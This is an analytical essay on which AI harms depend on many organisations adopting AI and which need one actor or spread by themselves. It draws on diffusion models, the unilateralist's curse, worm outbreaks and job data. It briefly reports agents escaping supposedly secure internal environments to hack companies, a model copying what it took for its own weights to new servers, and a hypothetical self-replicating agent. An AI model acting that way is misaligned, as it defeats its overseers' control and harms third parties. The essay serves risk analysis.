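# Which AI risks depend on people choosing to adopt AI, and which do not

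## What does it mean for a harm to depend on a decision to adopt AI?

Harms from artificial intelligence (AI) differ in how many people must first choose to use it. When an insurance company replaces its clerks with AI, the clerks lose their jobs because managers bought a system, connected it to the company's records and let it handle claims. If the managers had refused, the clerks would have kept their jobs. But a computer worm (a program that copies itself from one machine to the next) that runs on an AI model can harm the same company even if its managers never bought any AI.

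Cautious buyers, slow procurement and strict regulators can delay the replacement of clerks by AI for years, but they do very little against a computer worm, which spreads without anyone deciding to buy it. Some of the disagreement about how dangerous AI is, and how quickly the danger could arrive, probably comes from people generalising from one of these cases.

### Adoption and diffusion

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI will transform society over decades, much as electricity did. It uses four terms that help to separate the steps involved. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots. Innovation is the development of products that consumers and businesses can use. Adoption is the decision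 of a person, team or organisation to use a technology. Diffusion is the wider social process by which adoption spreads and institutions adjust to it, which may involve changes to the structure of firms, social norms and laws.

Electrification shows that diffusion can come long after adoption. For nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station, electric dynamos had little visible effect on productivity statistics. Factory owners who installed electric power gained little from it until they had redesigned the factory around the production line and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of AI. A company can release a new product to everyone online in a day, but people need time to adapt their habits and workflows to it.

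In their view, AI helps or harms people mainly once it is in use, not while developers are building it, so faster progress in the laboratory does not translate directly into faster harm. If that held for every serious harm, each one would depend on many adopters, and every adopter would have a chance to refuse.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, takes a different view in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). It argues that a developer can expose the public to large risks merely by possessing a powerful model or using it internally. Thieves might steal the model, employees might misuse it, or the model might pursue aims its developer or user did not intend, which is called misalignment.

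### Six decision points

Here, a pathway means a causal chain from the existence of an AI system to a harm. A decision point is a step at which a person or body could refuse and so stop a given use of AI. Listing the decision points helps to compare the two positions. A commercial model usually passes six, in roughly this order.

1. A developer decides to train the model. METR considers this step much harder to reverse than the later ones. A developer can stop using a model or withdraw it from customers, and the risks of that use stop too. Once the weights exist (the numerical parameters that make up the trained model), someone can steal them, even if the developer never trains the model any further.

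2. The developer decides on internal use, which means testing or using the model inside its own organisation, before or without release. This step matters more than its low visibility suggests. In August 2026 Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, in *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (2026), described how agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal using software tools.

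3. The developer decides whether to release the model, and in what form. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can cut customers off later. If it publishes open weights, meaning parameters that anyone can run on their own hardware, it gives up that power, because it cannot recall the copies.

4. A regulator decides whether to permit the model or a particular use of it. Many uses of AI need no permission. Medical devices in the United States do come under the Food and Drug Administration, and the European Union's AI Act places strict requirements on high-risk systems. Approval can also come before release. In July 2026 Hiscott and colleagues, in *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (2026), reported that OpenAI had first limited its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners" because the US government had asked for time to assess its capabilities. The government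 had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict access to two of its models.

5. A person, team or organisation decides to adopt the model.

6. The adopter decides how much to delegate. Delegation means giving an AI system permissions or authority to act without approval of each step. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the latest edition of an international scientific assessment, distinguishes a system's access (to the internet, say, or to cloud computing) from its permissions (to run code, make payments or open accounts). It also separates out criticality, the importance of whatever the system is connected to. A customer service chatbot and an agent with the run of a company's cloud servers may contain the same model and still differ greatly in the damage they could do.

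Few harms pass through all six. A thief who takes the weights straight after training bypasses release, approval and everyone else's adoption, as does an employee who misuses a model during internal use. A refusal therefore protects people only from harms that depend on the step being refused. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make the general point in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that blocking an essential step lowers the risk from that pathway, but one has to check for alternative routes before claiming that overall risk has fallen.

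The people harmed often make none of these decisions. The clerks did not choose the claims system, and the companies the agents broke into had no say in how OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal environments. METR contrasts this with cars, children's toys and medical devices, where the main risk falls on the consumer and testing before sale is standard. METR argues that a developer who builds a model in secret puts members of the public at risk without their knowledge or consent.

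Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, makes a similar distinction, calling a risk's reach "internalized" if the consequences fall mostly on those directly involved in the activity and "externalized" if they spill over onto others. This does not quite capture consent, because Chin lists attacks with biological and other mass-casualty weapons as internalized, which seems to count the targets of an attack as directly involved in it.

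### The test and the three classes

We can classify most harms by asking whether they could still happen if everyone except one person, company or government refused to use AI.

A pathway is adoption-dependent if its harm requires many separate parties to choose to use AI. Other pathways need only one willing party, whatever everyone else decides. Such a pathway is single-actor if the harm stops growing when that party stops, and self-spreading if the harm keeps growing without further human choices to run the system. Self-spreading pathways form a separate class because the party that started one can no longer stop the harm by changing its mind.

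One model can feature in all three. An example would be an imaginary system that is good at office work and writing software, and whose developer has published the weights.

In one adoption-dependent pathway, insurers, banks and public agencies across a country adopt AI for their paperwork, and within a few years clerical work shrinks to a fraction of its former size. The harm depends on their decisions because the occupation would have shrunk a little less if any one of those employers had held back, and would have survived almost intact if all but one had.

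In a single-actor pathway, the harm depends on only one person's decision to use AI. For example, a criminal might download a model's weights and use them to defraud pensioners. Neither the pensioners nor anyone else has to use AI for this to happen. The fraud ends when the police arrest the criminal, though the money may be gone.

In a self-spreading pathway, someone else runs the model as an agent that copies itself onto other people's computers and runs there without the owners' knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that in at least one laboratory study, a model copied weights presented to it as its own to new servers. If the copies can keep finding machines to run on, switching off the first computer does not stop them.

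The weights are identical in each case, so the pathway to a harm determines whether it depends on adoption, and examining the model alone cannot settle the question. Certifying a model as "adoption-dependent" without specifying the pathway would make little sense.

Applying the test requires specifying the scale of the harm. When one insurer dismisses its clerks, the harm depends only on that insurer's decision, so on a literal reading it is a single-actor harm. The decline of clerical work as an occupation depends on thousands of such decisions. The adoption-dependent class is meant for harms on that larger scale, to an occupation, an industry or a society.

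A regulator's refusal also counts only for people who obey it. It can stop a law-abiding manufacturer from selling a medical device, but not a fraudster who never applies for approval. A company that protects its computers badly has made a choice, but not a choice to use AI, so its carelessness does not make the damage from a worm an adoption-dependent harm.

Harms are harder to classify when one company dominates a market. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and, by misbehaving, destroys data on a catastrophic scale. This harm depends on adoption, even though it looks like one company's failure, because the agent could reach so many devices only after millions of people had bought them. By the time the agent fails, it is too late for those buyers to refuse.

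The test also does not measure how likely a harm is. A harm that one person could cause may be very unlikely because almost nobody has both the skill and the wish to cause it, while a harm that needs a million adopters may be close to certain if adoption is profitable. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, raises the counter-argument that nimble start-ups, lightly regulated countries and companies that ignore the rules might adopt AI early and out-compete the cautious. Each cautious firm could still refuse to adopt AI, but it would lose its market.

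Every pathway in every class involves some human decisions. Somebody trained the model and somebody first ran it, usually on a machine that somebody had connected to a network. "Self-spreading" describes how a harm grows after that. People can still resist a self-spreading system by disconnecting machines or repairing the flaws it exploits. These defences require effort and speed from people who may not know they are under attack, whereas an organisation can decline to adopt AI by doing nothing.

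When a harm depends on adoption, organisations might prevent it by declining to adopt the system or by insisting on a trial period first. This adds a layer of protection between upstream safeguards, which act on the model and its developer, and downstream safeguards, which act where the model is used or where harm would occur. Narayanan and Kapoor rely heavily on this layer. They describe a robot that is told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible, and that ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down, and no one would give it more consequential work. "The path to adoption", they write, requires a system to demonstrate "appropriate behavior in increasingly consequential situations".

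The argument is strong for a system that can do serious damage only after many organisations have come to trust it, but much weaker where one operator can run a capable system without asking anybody. Narayanan and Kapoor mention such a case, in which an agent run by "a relatively inconspicuous deployer" escapes and copies itself. They treat it as a form of misalignment, and regard catastrophic misalignment as by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. Their main answer to it is downstream defence, such as better cybersecurity, which does not depend on anyone's reluctance to adopt AI.

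### How this cuts across older classifications

Researchers have often classified AI risks, mostly by motive, timing or the form of the damage. None of these classifications shows how many parties must agree to adopt AI for a harm to occur.

For some years, AI risks were usually divided into misuse, in which people use AI unethically, and accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) added structural risk, in which technology changes the incentives and surroundings that people act in. Their leading example is nuclear deterrence. If AI allowed one state to track another's missiles and submarines, both might feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis, even if no one had misused anything and every system had worked as designed. They also class labour displacement as a structural risk.

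Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish the categories with a test similar to the one above. For misuse and accidents, they write, the focus is on a single agent who could greatly reduce the chance of harm by behaving differently. For structural risks, changing one agent's behaviour barely changes the risk. Their criterion is whether any one party is *necessary* for the harm, while the test used here is whether one party is *sufficient*. The two give roughly the same result for job losses, since no single employer is necessary or sufficient. They give different results for a dangerous tool that thousands of people hold. The danger is structural by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's criterion, because no holder is necessary when another could do the same, but it is single-actor by the test here, because any one holder is sufficient.

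Their own case study also fits more than one category. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a person. The car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors. The apparent technical accident therefore stemmed from career and market pressure. The pathway is close to single-actor, because Uber put the car on the road, the death did not depend on any other company using self-driving cars, and only Uber or a regulator could have kept the car off the street.

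Timing is another common basis for sorting risks. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) collected 1,725 risks from 74 documents in a database they continue to update. Where the description allows, they code each risk by who or what causes it, whether it is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment. About 62% arise after deployment and 13% before; the rest span both phases or have no stated timing. These percentages reflect which risks earlier authors chose to list and don't measure how likely or severe those risks are. Slattery and colleagues suggest that too much attention to the period after deployment may cause people to miss threats from development. They also concede that their timing categories are a simplification, since developers now deploy, monitor, retrain and update their models in continuous cycles.

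The term "after deployment" also fails to distinguish harms that one person can cause by using AI from harms that require very many people to adopt it. It covers both a fraud by one person and the decline of an occupation. METR groups the two in the same way when it grants, in its post, that testing before release would be the right focus if most AI risks came from "malicious end-users or mass adoption".

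*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI might cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Under the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's resilience until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

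Accumulative risk corresponds only loosely to adoption-dependent pathways, and decisive risk only loosely to the other two classes. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, Kasirzadeh's accumulative account relies largely on threat actors such as cyberattackers, each of whom can act alone. Conversely, a sudden takeover might be possible only after many institutions had handed authority to AI systems over a period of years. Sienicki and Sienicki treat such a transfer of authority as a pathway in its own right, leading through the erosion of human agency to permanent disempowerment. They add that delegation alone does not amount to permanent disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement.

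The distinction closest to the one used here is between active and passive loss of control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (2025) describes active loss of control as an AI system behaving in ways that undermine human control. In passive loss of control, people stop exercising meaningful oversight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explicitly links the passive kind to the "broad adoption" of AI and to over-reliance on it for decisions and other important functions, so it depends on adoption almost by definition.

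It is harder to tell whether active loss of control depends on adoption. The same report lists three conditions for it: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that offers the opportunity. People supply the environment, but the report does not specify how many people that takes. It refers to contexts in which systems "have or can gain" the access to cause harm. If a system could gain most of that access by itself, one developer's internal use might be enough to start the process, and the system might then spread without further help. Otherwise, banks, grid operators and government departments would each have to grant it permissions first, and any of them could decline.

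## How does the number of people who must agree change the risk?

If a public campaign made everyone half as willing to use AI, employers would automate clerical work more slowly. But among a hundred would-be fraudsters, at least one would very probably still use it to commit fraud, and an AI agent that was already copying itself would not slow down.

Three simple models explain these differences. Apart from measurements of real computer worms, their inputs are illustrative numbers that keep the arithmetic easy to follow and do not estimate any actual AI risk.

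### When many must agree

In an adoption-dependent pathway, harm grows with the share of possible adopters who have adopted. The simplest assumption is that it grows in proportion, so that if half of employers automate their clerical work, half the jobs go. The remaining question is how fast the share rises. Forecasters often use the Bass model, which the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in 1969 to predict sales of new products. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, give it as

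dF/dt = (1 − F)(p + qF)

F is the share of eventual adopters who have adopted by time t, so 1 − F is the share still holding out. The coefficient of innovation, p, is the rate at which holdouts adopt of their own accord. The coefficient of imitation, q, measures how strongly existing adopters influence them. At first nearly all growth comes from p. Imitation becomes the main source as F rises, and growth slows again once few holdouts remain, so F follows an S-shaped curve over time.

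If no one has adopted at the start, F reaches ½ at time ln(2 + q/p)/(p + q). With p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 a year, which are close to the averages for past products, half of the eventual adopters have adopted within about 6.5 years. Only 4% adopt in the first year, and a third have adopted by the end of the fifth.

Halving both p and q doubles the time it takes to reach any level of adoption, so half-adoption takes 13 years, and the share at year five falls from 33% to 12%. General reluctance therefore reduces the harm from the start and gives workers and governments more time to adjust. It does not prevent the harm, because the same employers all adopt eventually. Prevention requires fewer eventual adopters. For example, a rule that permanently kept a fifth of employers from adopting would cut the harm by about a fifth at every date.

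Refusals also reinforce one another. Langrené and colleagues describe a version of the model for individuals in which each holdout's rate of adoption is p plus q times the share who have already adopted. An employer that declines therefore slightly reduces the pressure on the rest. Some products never spread widely. For example, the Dvorak keyboard, designed in 1932 to be easier to use than QWERTY, never displaced it.

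The dates are much less reliable than the general shape. Sultan, Farley and Lehmann (1990), in *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models*, pooled 213 applications and related the models' coefficients to the type of innovation, the country and the estimation method. *Scenarios for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles in Europe* (2025) uses p = 0.002, which, combined with q = 0.38, would delay half-adoption from 6.5 years to nearly 14.

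Early sales figures may not help much either. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026), a Bass model's forecasts of later adoption were off by 47% on average, compared with 16% for the best alternative, because diffusion was still too early to show the S-shape. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) finds few quantitative studies of AI diffusion, and cites one of a US higher education institution where adoption was 2.34 times as fast as the classical benchmarks. If the whole curve above were that much faster, half-adoption would take under three years, but one institution is weak evidence about a whole economy.

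### When one is enough

In a single-actor pathway, what matters first is whether anybody acts at all. Suppose n parties could each cause the harm, and each does so with probability p (now an ordinary probability, unrelated to the Bass coefficient). Each party holds back with probability 1 − p. If they decide independently, all of them hold back with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one acts is

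1 − (1 − p)^n

With 100 parties and p = 5%, five parties act on average, and the chance that at least one acts is 99.4%. The table shows what happens as p falls.

| Chance that each party acts | Average number who act | Chance that at least one acts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 99.4% |
| 2.5% | 2.5 | 92.0% |
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 39.4% |
| 0.05% | 0.05 | 4.9% |

Halving p halves the number of users but leaves a 92% chance that somebody acts. Bringing that chance under 5% requires cutting p to about a hundredth of its original value. Even then, the 5% covers only one round of decisions, and if the parties decide afresh every year, the chance over ten years is 39%. Reducing the number of parties is no easier. If p is 5%, the chance that somebody acts is 92% with 50 parties, 40% with ten, and 5% only with a single party.

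How much this matters depends on the harm. If each fraudster robs different pensioners, halving the number of fraudsters roughly halves the losses, so persuasion works about as well as it does against job losses. The 92% matters most when the first actor does nearly all the damage, for instance by publishing a dangerous secret that nobody can take back.

This can happen without malice. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine several people who could each take a step alone. All of them want only the common good, and each acts if the step looks beneficial on balance, but their estimates contain random errors. When the step is in fact harmful, the most optimistic person determines whether it is taken, and that person's estimate tends to be further above the truth in a larger group.

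In their worked example, the true value of the step is −1, and the errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One person deciding alone would wrongly go ahead 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one does is about 50%. The formula is the same as before, but p is now the chance of an honest mistake. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies the argument to the leading AI developers: even if all of them were purely altruistic, having more uncoordinated firms would raise the odds that one took a harmful step by mistake.

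The same paper also considers the reverse case, in which any one party can block a step. The five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council each have a veto, so a worthwhile resolution can fail because one of them misjudges it. If 100 parties all had to agree, and each was independently 95% likely to say yes, the chance of agreement would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. Requiring everyone's consent would therefore make both dangerous and useful projects very unlikely to go ahead.

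To counter the curse, Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position make themselves less likely to act alone. They could pool their information or hold a majority vote. If they cannot communicate, each could demand a stronger case before acting. In one version of the model, a person should act only if they estimate the value of acting to be above 0 when they alone could act, 0.54 when two people could, and 1 when four could. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA until a conference at Asilomar the following February agreed on guidelines. All of these approaches depend on people wanting to cooperate, which a fraudster has no reason to do.

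Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is "not at all clear" that such restraint would have improved history. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought it wrong. One reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, takes up that concession. Another, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, argues that people are wrong to think the curse affects every kind of agent. This objection affects the arithmetic as well as the ethics, because p need not stay fixed as n grows. Careful people become more cautious when they know that many others could act, but careless and malicious people don't, and in a large group they are the most likely to act.

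Economists have studied a similar problem with public goods, which benefit people whether or not they contributed. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished three ways contributions can combine. They may add up, or the level for everyone may be set by the smallest contribution (the weakest-link rule) or the largest (the best-shot rule).

Each employer that holds back from automating clerical work saves some jobs, so the benefit of restraint is roughly additive. Keeping a dangerous secret is a weakest-link good, because the secret gets out if even one of 100 holders talks. Writing a patch for a software flaw is closer to a best-shot good, because one good patch can serve everybody.

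Hirshleifer's result for weakest-link goods looks encouraging. People contribute closer to the right amount than they do for goods that depend on total contributions, because nobody can count on others to make up for their neglect. Harrison and Hirshleifer's experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* strongly confirmed the predicted pattern.

There is less reason for encouragement when groups are large and varied. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies the three rules to computer security. When parties differ in their costs, adding more of them makes a system more reliable if their efforts add up, but less reliable if it depends on the weakest link. In the weakest-link case, the party with the least to gain from safety, relative to its cost, sets the level, and the others have no reason to do more than match it. That level can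 fall to zero if one party is a criminal who profits from failure and so makes no effort.

Acting alone is also easier when it is cheap. Weitzman (2012), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, calls this a "free driver" problem. Weitzman's example is blocking sunlight with reflective particles in the stratosphere, which costs so little that one state that believed it was in danger could do it for the whole planet. Weitzman proposes deciding by supermajority vote. Like the remedies for the unilateralist's curse, this works only if the states that lose the vote comply.

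### When no further choice is needed

In 1859 a livestock farmer named Thomas Austin had a dozen or two European rabbits brought to Australia. Bostrom and colleagues use this as an example of the unilateralist's curse, since many other people could have introduced rabbits and had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. By then it didn't matter how many other landowners thought importing them was a bad idea.

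A self-spreading pathway works in the same way. Suppose each copy of a program makes new copies at a rate of b a day, and defenders remove copies at a rate of d a day. One copy grows on average to

exp((b − d)t)

copies after t days. With b = 0.5 and d = 0.15, the net growth rate is 0.35 a day. Copies double every two days, and one becomes 1,000 in about 20 days.

Discouraging people from starting the process achieves little unless it discourages all of them. Persuasion that cuts the number of initial copies from two to one delays growth by only one doubling, or two days. Removing copies faster helps more, since doubling the removal rate d to 0.3 extends the time to reach 1,000 copies from 20 days to 35. But d must exceed b to stop the growth. At d = 0.6, the number of copies halves every week.

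These are averages, and luck matters a great deal at the beginning because defenders may remove the first copy before it reproduces. If copying and removal happen at random at the original rates, a line that starts from one copy has a d/b, or 30%, chance of dying out. The chance that the lines from ten independent copies all die out is about six in a million.

The Code Red worm shows how far removal can lag behind copying. In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and claffy counted more than 359,000 computers that the worm infected in under 14 hours on 19 July 2001. The number of infected computers doubled every 37 minutes, a continuous net growth rate of about 2,700% a day. Microsoft had published a patch more than three weeks earlier. In the last week of July, despite heavy news coverage, the number of patched machines rose by an average of only 1.5% a day. The two rates come from different weeks,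 but they differ more than a thousandfold. Most infected machines stopped spreading the worm on the night of 19 July only because its author had programmed it to stop at midnight.

The Slammer worm of January 2003 spread far faster. The number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, according to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003). The same team's fuller study, *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), found that the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes and infected at least 75,000. Many sites began blocking its traffic within an hour, but by then it had already infected almost every machine it could. The team concluded that only automated defences could respond in time.

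Neither worm could grow exponentially for long, because the stock of vulnerable machines was limited. As more machines were infected, more of each worm's attempts to spread reached machines that it had already infected or could not infect. Slammer also clogged the networks it spread through. Multiplying b by the share of the original stock that is still vulnerable is a simple way to include the limit. With b = 0.5 and d = 0.15, copies would then level off at 70% of the stock if cleaned machines can be reinfected. Code Red could reinfect machines because restarting a computer removed the worm but did not fix the flaw.

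Defenders can also use the limit by repairing machines before an outbreak. At these rates, if owners had permanently repaired more than 70% of the vulnerable machines, each copy would on average make less than one replacement before its removal, and the outbreak would shrink. Code Red showed why owners might not make these repairs. Infections rose at about eight in the morning, local time, and fell as people went home, so Moore, Shannon and claffy suspected that many of the machines were office computers whose users did not know they were running a web server.

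The worms' speeds do not apply to AI. Slammer was 376 bytes long, whereas a capable model's weights take up many gigabytes and need suitable hardware, which should lower b and reduce the number of usable machines. But an agent that could find new security flaws might increase that number as it spread.

### Linked choices and unequal actors

The figure of 99.4% is correct only if the 100 parties decide independently, which they often don't. Suppose they all depend on one supplier, there is a 5% chance that it lets them go ahead, and all 100 act if it does. The average number who act is still five, but the chance that anyone acts drops to 5%. With ten suppliers serving ten parties each, the chance that anyone acts is 40%. Sharing a supplier makes incidents rarer but larger. It also lets one company refuse on everyone's behalf.

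Harms that depend on adoption are also affected when people's choices influence one another. The Bass model already includes imitation, and competition may push others to keep up with the boldest adopters. Harm also may not grow in proportion to adoption when adopters share suppliers. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) highlights the concern that agents built partly from the same components could share vulnerabilities and ways of failing. If most insurers ran their claims on one model, a single fault could disrupt all of them on the same day, whereas the same fault early in adoption would have caused only minor, local disruption.

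Harm also differs by actor. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models a developer's decision to withhold a model's weights. Sophisticated adversaries can steal the weights or find a substitute, which takes them about 1.05 years on average in the illustrative baseline. Defenders with fewer resources need about 1.43 years, so withholding delays them longer than it delays the adversaries. Opportunists have almost no other way to get access, so withholding keeps most of them out. Commey does not conclude that developers should publish the weights, because misuse by opportunists and the impossibility of recalling copies can outweigh the benefit to defenders. Commey assumes that each group's search for a substitute is independent, which excludes a leak that supplies everyone at once.

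A precaution can look more effective than it is if it stops only the less capable actors. Suppose that 90 of the 100 parties are opportunists and ten are well equipped, that each has a 5% chance of acting, and that withholding the weights stops all the opportunists and none of the others. The average number who act falls by 90%, from 5 to 0.5, but the chance that at least one acts is still 40%. If each well-equipped party would do a hundred times as much damage as an opportunist, the expected damage falls by only 8%.

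## How does AI displace workers, and whose decisions does that require?

Job losses are the clearest case of a harm that depends on employers adopting AI. Even after a model can process insurance claims, several more steps must happen before a clerk is dismissed. Employers can stop or stall at any of these steps, and many have.

The most consistent change in the employment data so far is that employers are hiring fewer young people for office and technical jobs. Researchers have found little sign of mass layoffs, and they disagree about how much of the decline in hiring is due to AI.

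### From a capable model to a lost job

Before a capable model can displace workers, it has to become a product that works in an ordinary workplace. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute describes a tool that the software company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the condition. The tool was a statistical predictor, not a language model, but buyers of newer systems also have to find out whether a product that does well in tests will work in their own workplace.

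Someone then has to buy the product, which is a slow process in large firms. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) describes this process for software. Programmers usually cannot install new tools on their work computers themselves. Legal, security and purchasing staff must first vet the supplier, check that company code and customer data will be safe, and negotiate a price. The paper follows 5,414 multinational firms after January 2023, when GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests and explains code, went on sale to businesses. All of them already paid for GitHub, where they stored their code, and Copilot had few serious competitors. By mid-2025, 62% of the firms had adopted Copilot.

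The next step is to reorganise work around the tool, as factory owners had to do with electric power. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, in 11 occupations that chatbots seemed likely to affect first, including office clerks, accountants, journalists and software developers. About 43% of employers encouraged staff to use chatbots, and 29% of those provided both a company chatbot and training. Workers used chatbots much more where employers made these efforts. Where employers did nothing, 41% of workers had tried a chatbot at work and 7% used one daily. Where employers offered encouragement, a company chatbot and training, the figures were 93% and 28%.

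Using a chatbot saves time on some tasks, but a job usually contains many tasks. Among the Danish users, 85% said they spent the time they saved on other work. Some of that work was new, such as checking AI output. Teachers reported new work detecting AI-written homework, and one in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot also reported extra work because of AI. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) finds a similar mix in a survey of 26,104 European workers who use computers. AI users were about 13 percentage points more likely than comparable non-users to say that technology had taken over some of their tasks, and 10 points more likely to say that it had created new ones. These answers don't show how many hours each change involved.

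Finally, the employer has to decide what to do with any spare capacity. It can keep everyone and produce more, dismiss people, or leave posts empty as staff depart. The last option takes the least effort, since when someone retires and the rest of the team copes, the employer just doesn't advertise the job. Jobs can disappear this way without any manager deciding to replace a person with AI, so it can be hard to say when anyone could have refused.

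Replacing freelancers with AI takes far fewer decisions. A client who needs a leaflet translated can try an AI system that afternoon, without consulting a procurement department or redesigning a workflow. This may help explain why Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect most economic effects of AI to be gradual, name copywriters and translators among the few occupations that had already lost many jobs.

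### What AI can do and how much employers use it

The Remote Labor Index, one of the most direct measures of AI's ability to do paid work, tests AI agents on real projects that clients paid freelancers to complete. An agent's score is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good as a human professional's. When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) introduced the test, the best agent scored 2.5%. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports a score of 41.3% for the company's Claude Fable 5.2 model, about twice that of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

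Use at work has not kept pace. Census Bureau figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) show that about a quarter of US businesses use AI, although the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. In McKinsey's survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, no more than before. These surveys cover different groups, so the share of McKinsey's companies that see an effect on profit can exceed the share of all US businesses that use AI.

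The index tests self-contained projects with a clear end product, while most employees have continuing duties, deal with colleagues and know things that nobody has written down. The gap between 41.3% and 16% therefore doesn't measure how many jobs employers could cut immediately. A client who uses a system that falls short on 59% of projects also needs someone who can tell good work from bad.

Still, the comparison supports the view that adoption is a separate constraint. The best score on the index rose about sixteenfold in 13 months, and the figures for business use and profit don't suggest a change on that scale. If capability alone determined job losses, every occupation done mainly at a computer should have had large losses in the past year.

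Forecasts of displacement depend heavily on how quickly employers adopt automation. *Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey report (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), estimates that about 11 million US workers in declining occupations may need to move to new jobs over the next decade. The estimate ranges from 6 million to 16 million, depending on the pace of adoption and how it affects employers' demand for labour.

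### What the employment records show

The broadest estimate of missing jobs comes from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group that former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), they extended the growth in US white-collar employment between 2005 and 2019 to the present. The trend implied about 33.4 million jobs, 1.5 million more than the actual number of about 31.9 million.

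White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The other 800,000 missing jobs are growth that the earlier trend predicted but that did not happen. That part of the estimate is reliable only if growth would have continued at its old rate. The researchers say that employers are not hiring people, rather than laying them off. They add that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may have contributed, and comparing employment with its earlier trend cannot separate those causes from AI.

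In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) compared employment across occupations, using records from the payroll company ADP that covered 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could plausibly do or speed up, and divided them into fifths. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Had the more exposed group kept pace, every 100 initial jobs would have become 110 instead of 89, a shortfall of 19%. By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025.

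Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employment at all ages in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%, against 6% across the whole sample, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no evidence of widespread displacement. The gap among young workers opened because employers hired fewer of them. Young workers also became less likely to leave or lose a job, and the drop was at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. A wave of AI dismissals would have made job losses more likely in the most exposed occupations.

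Some details are consistent with AI causing the declines. They were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people mostly use it to assist their own work. Interest rates look like a weak alternative explanation, at least for the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. In a regression comparing those groups, the relative decline for young workers was 17.9 percentage points, and 17.8 after adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates.

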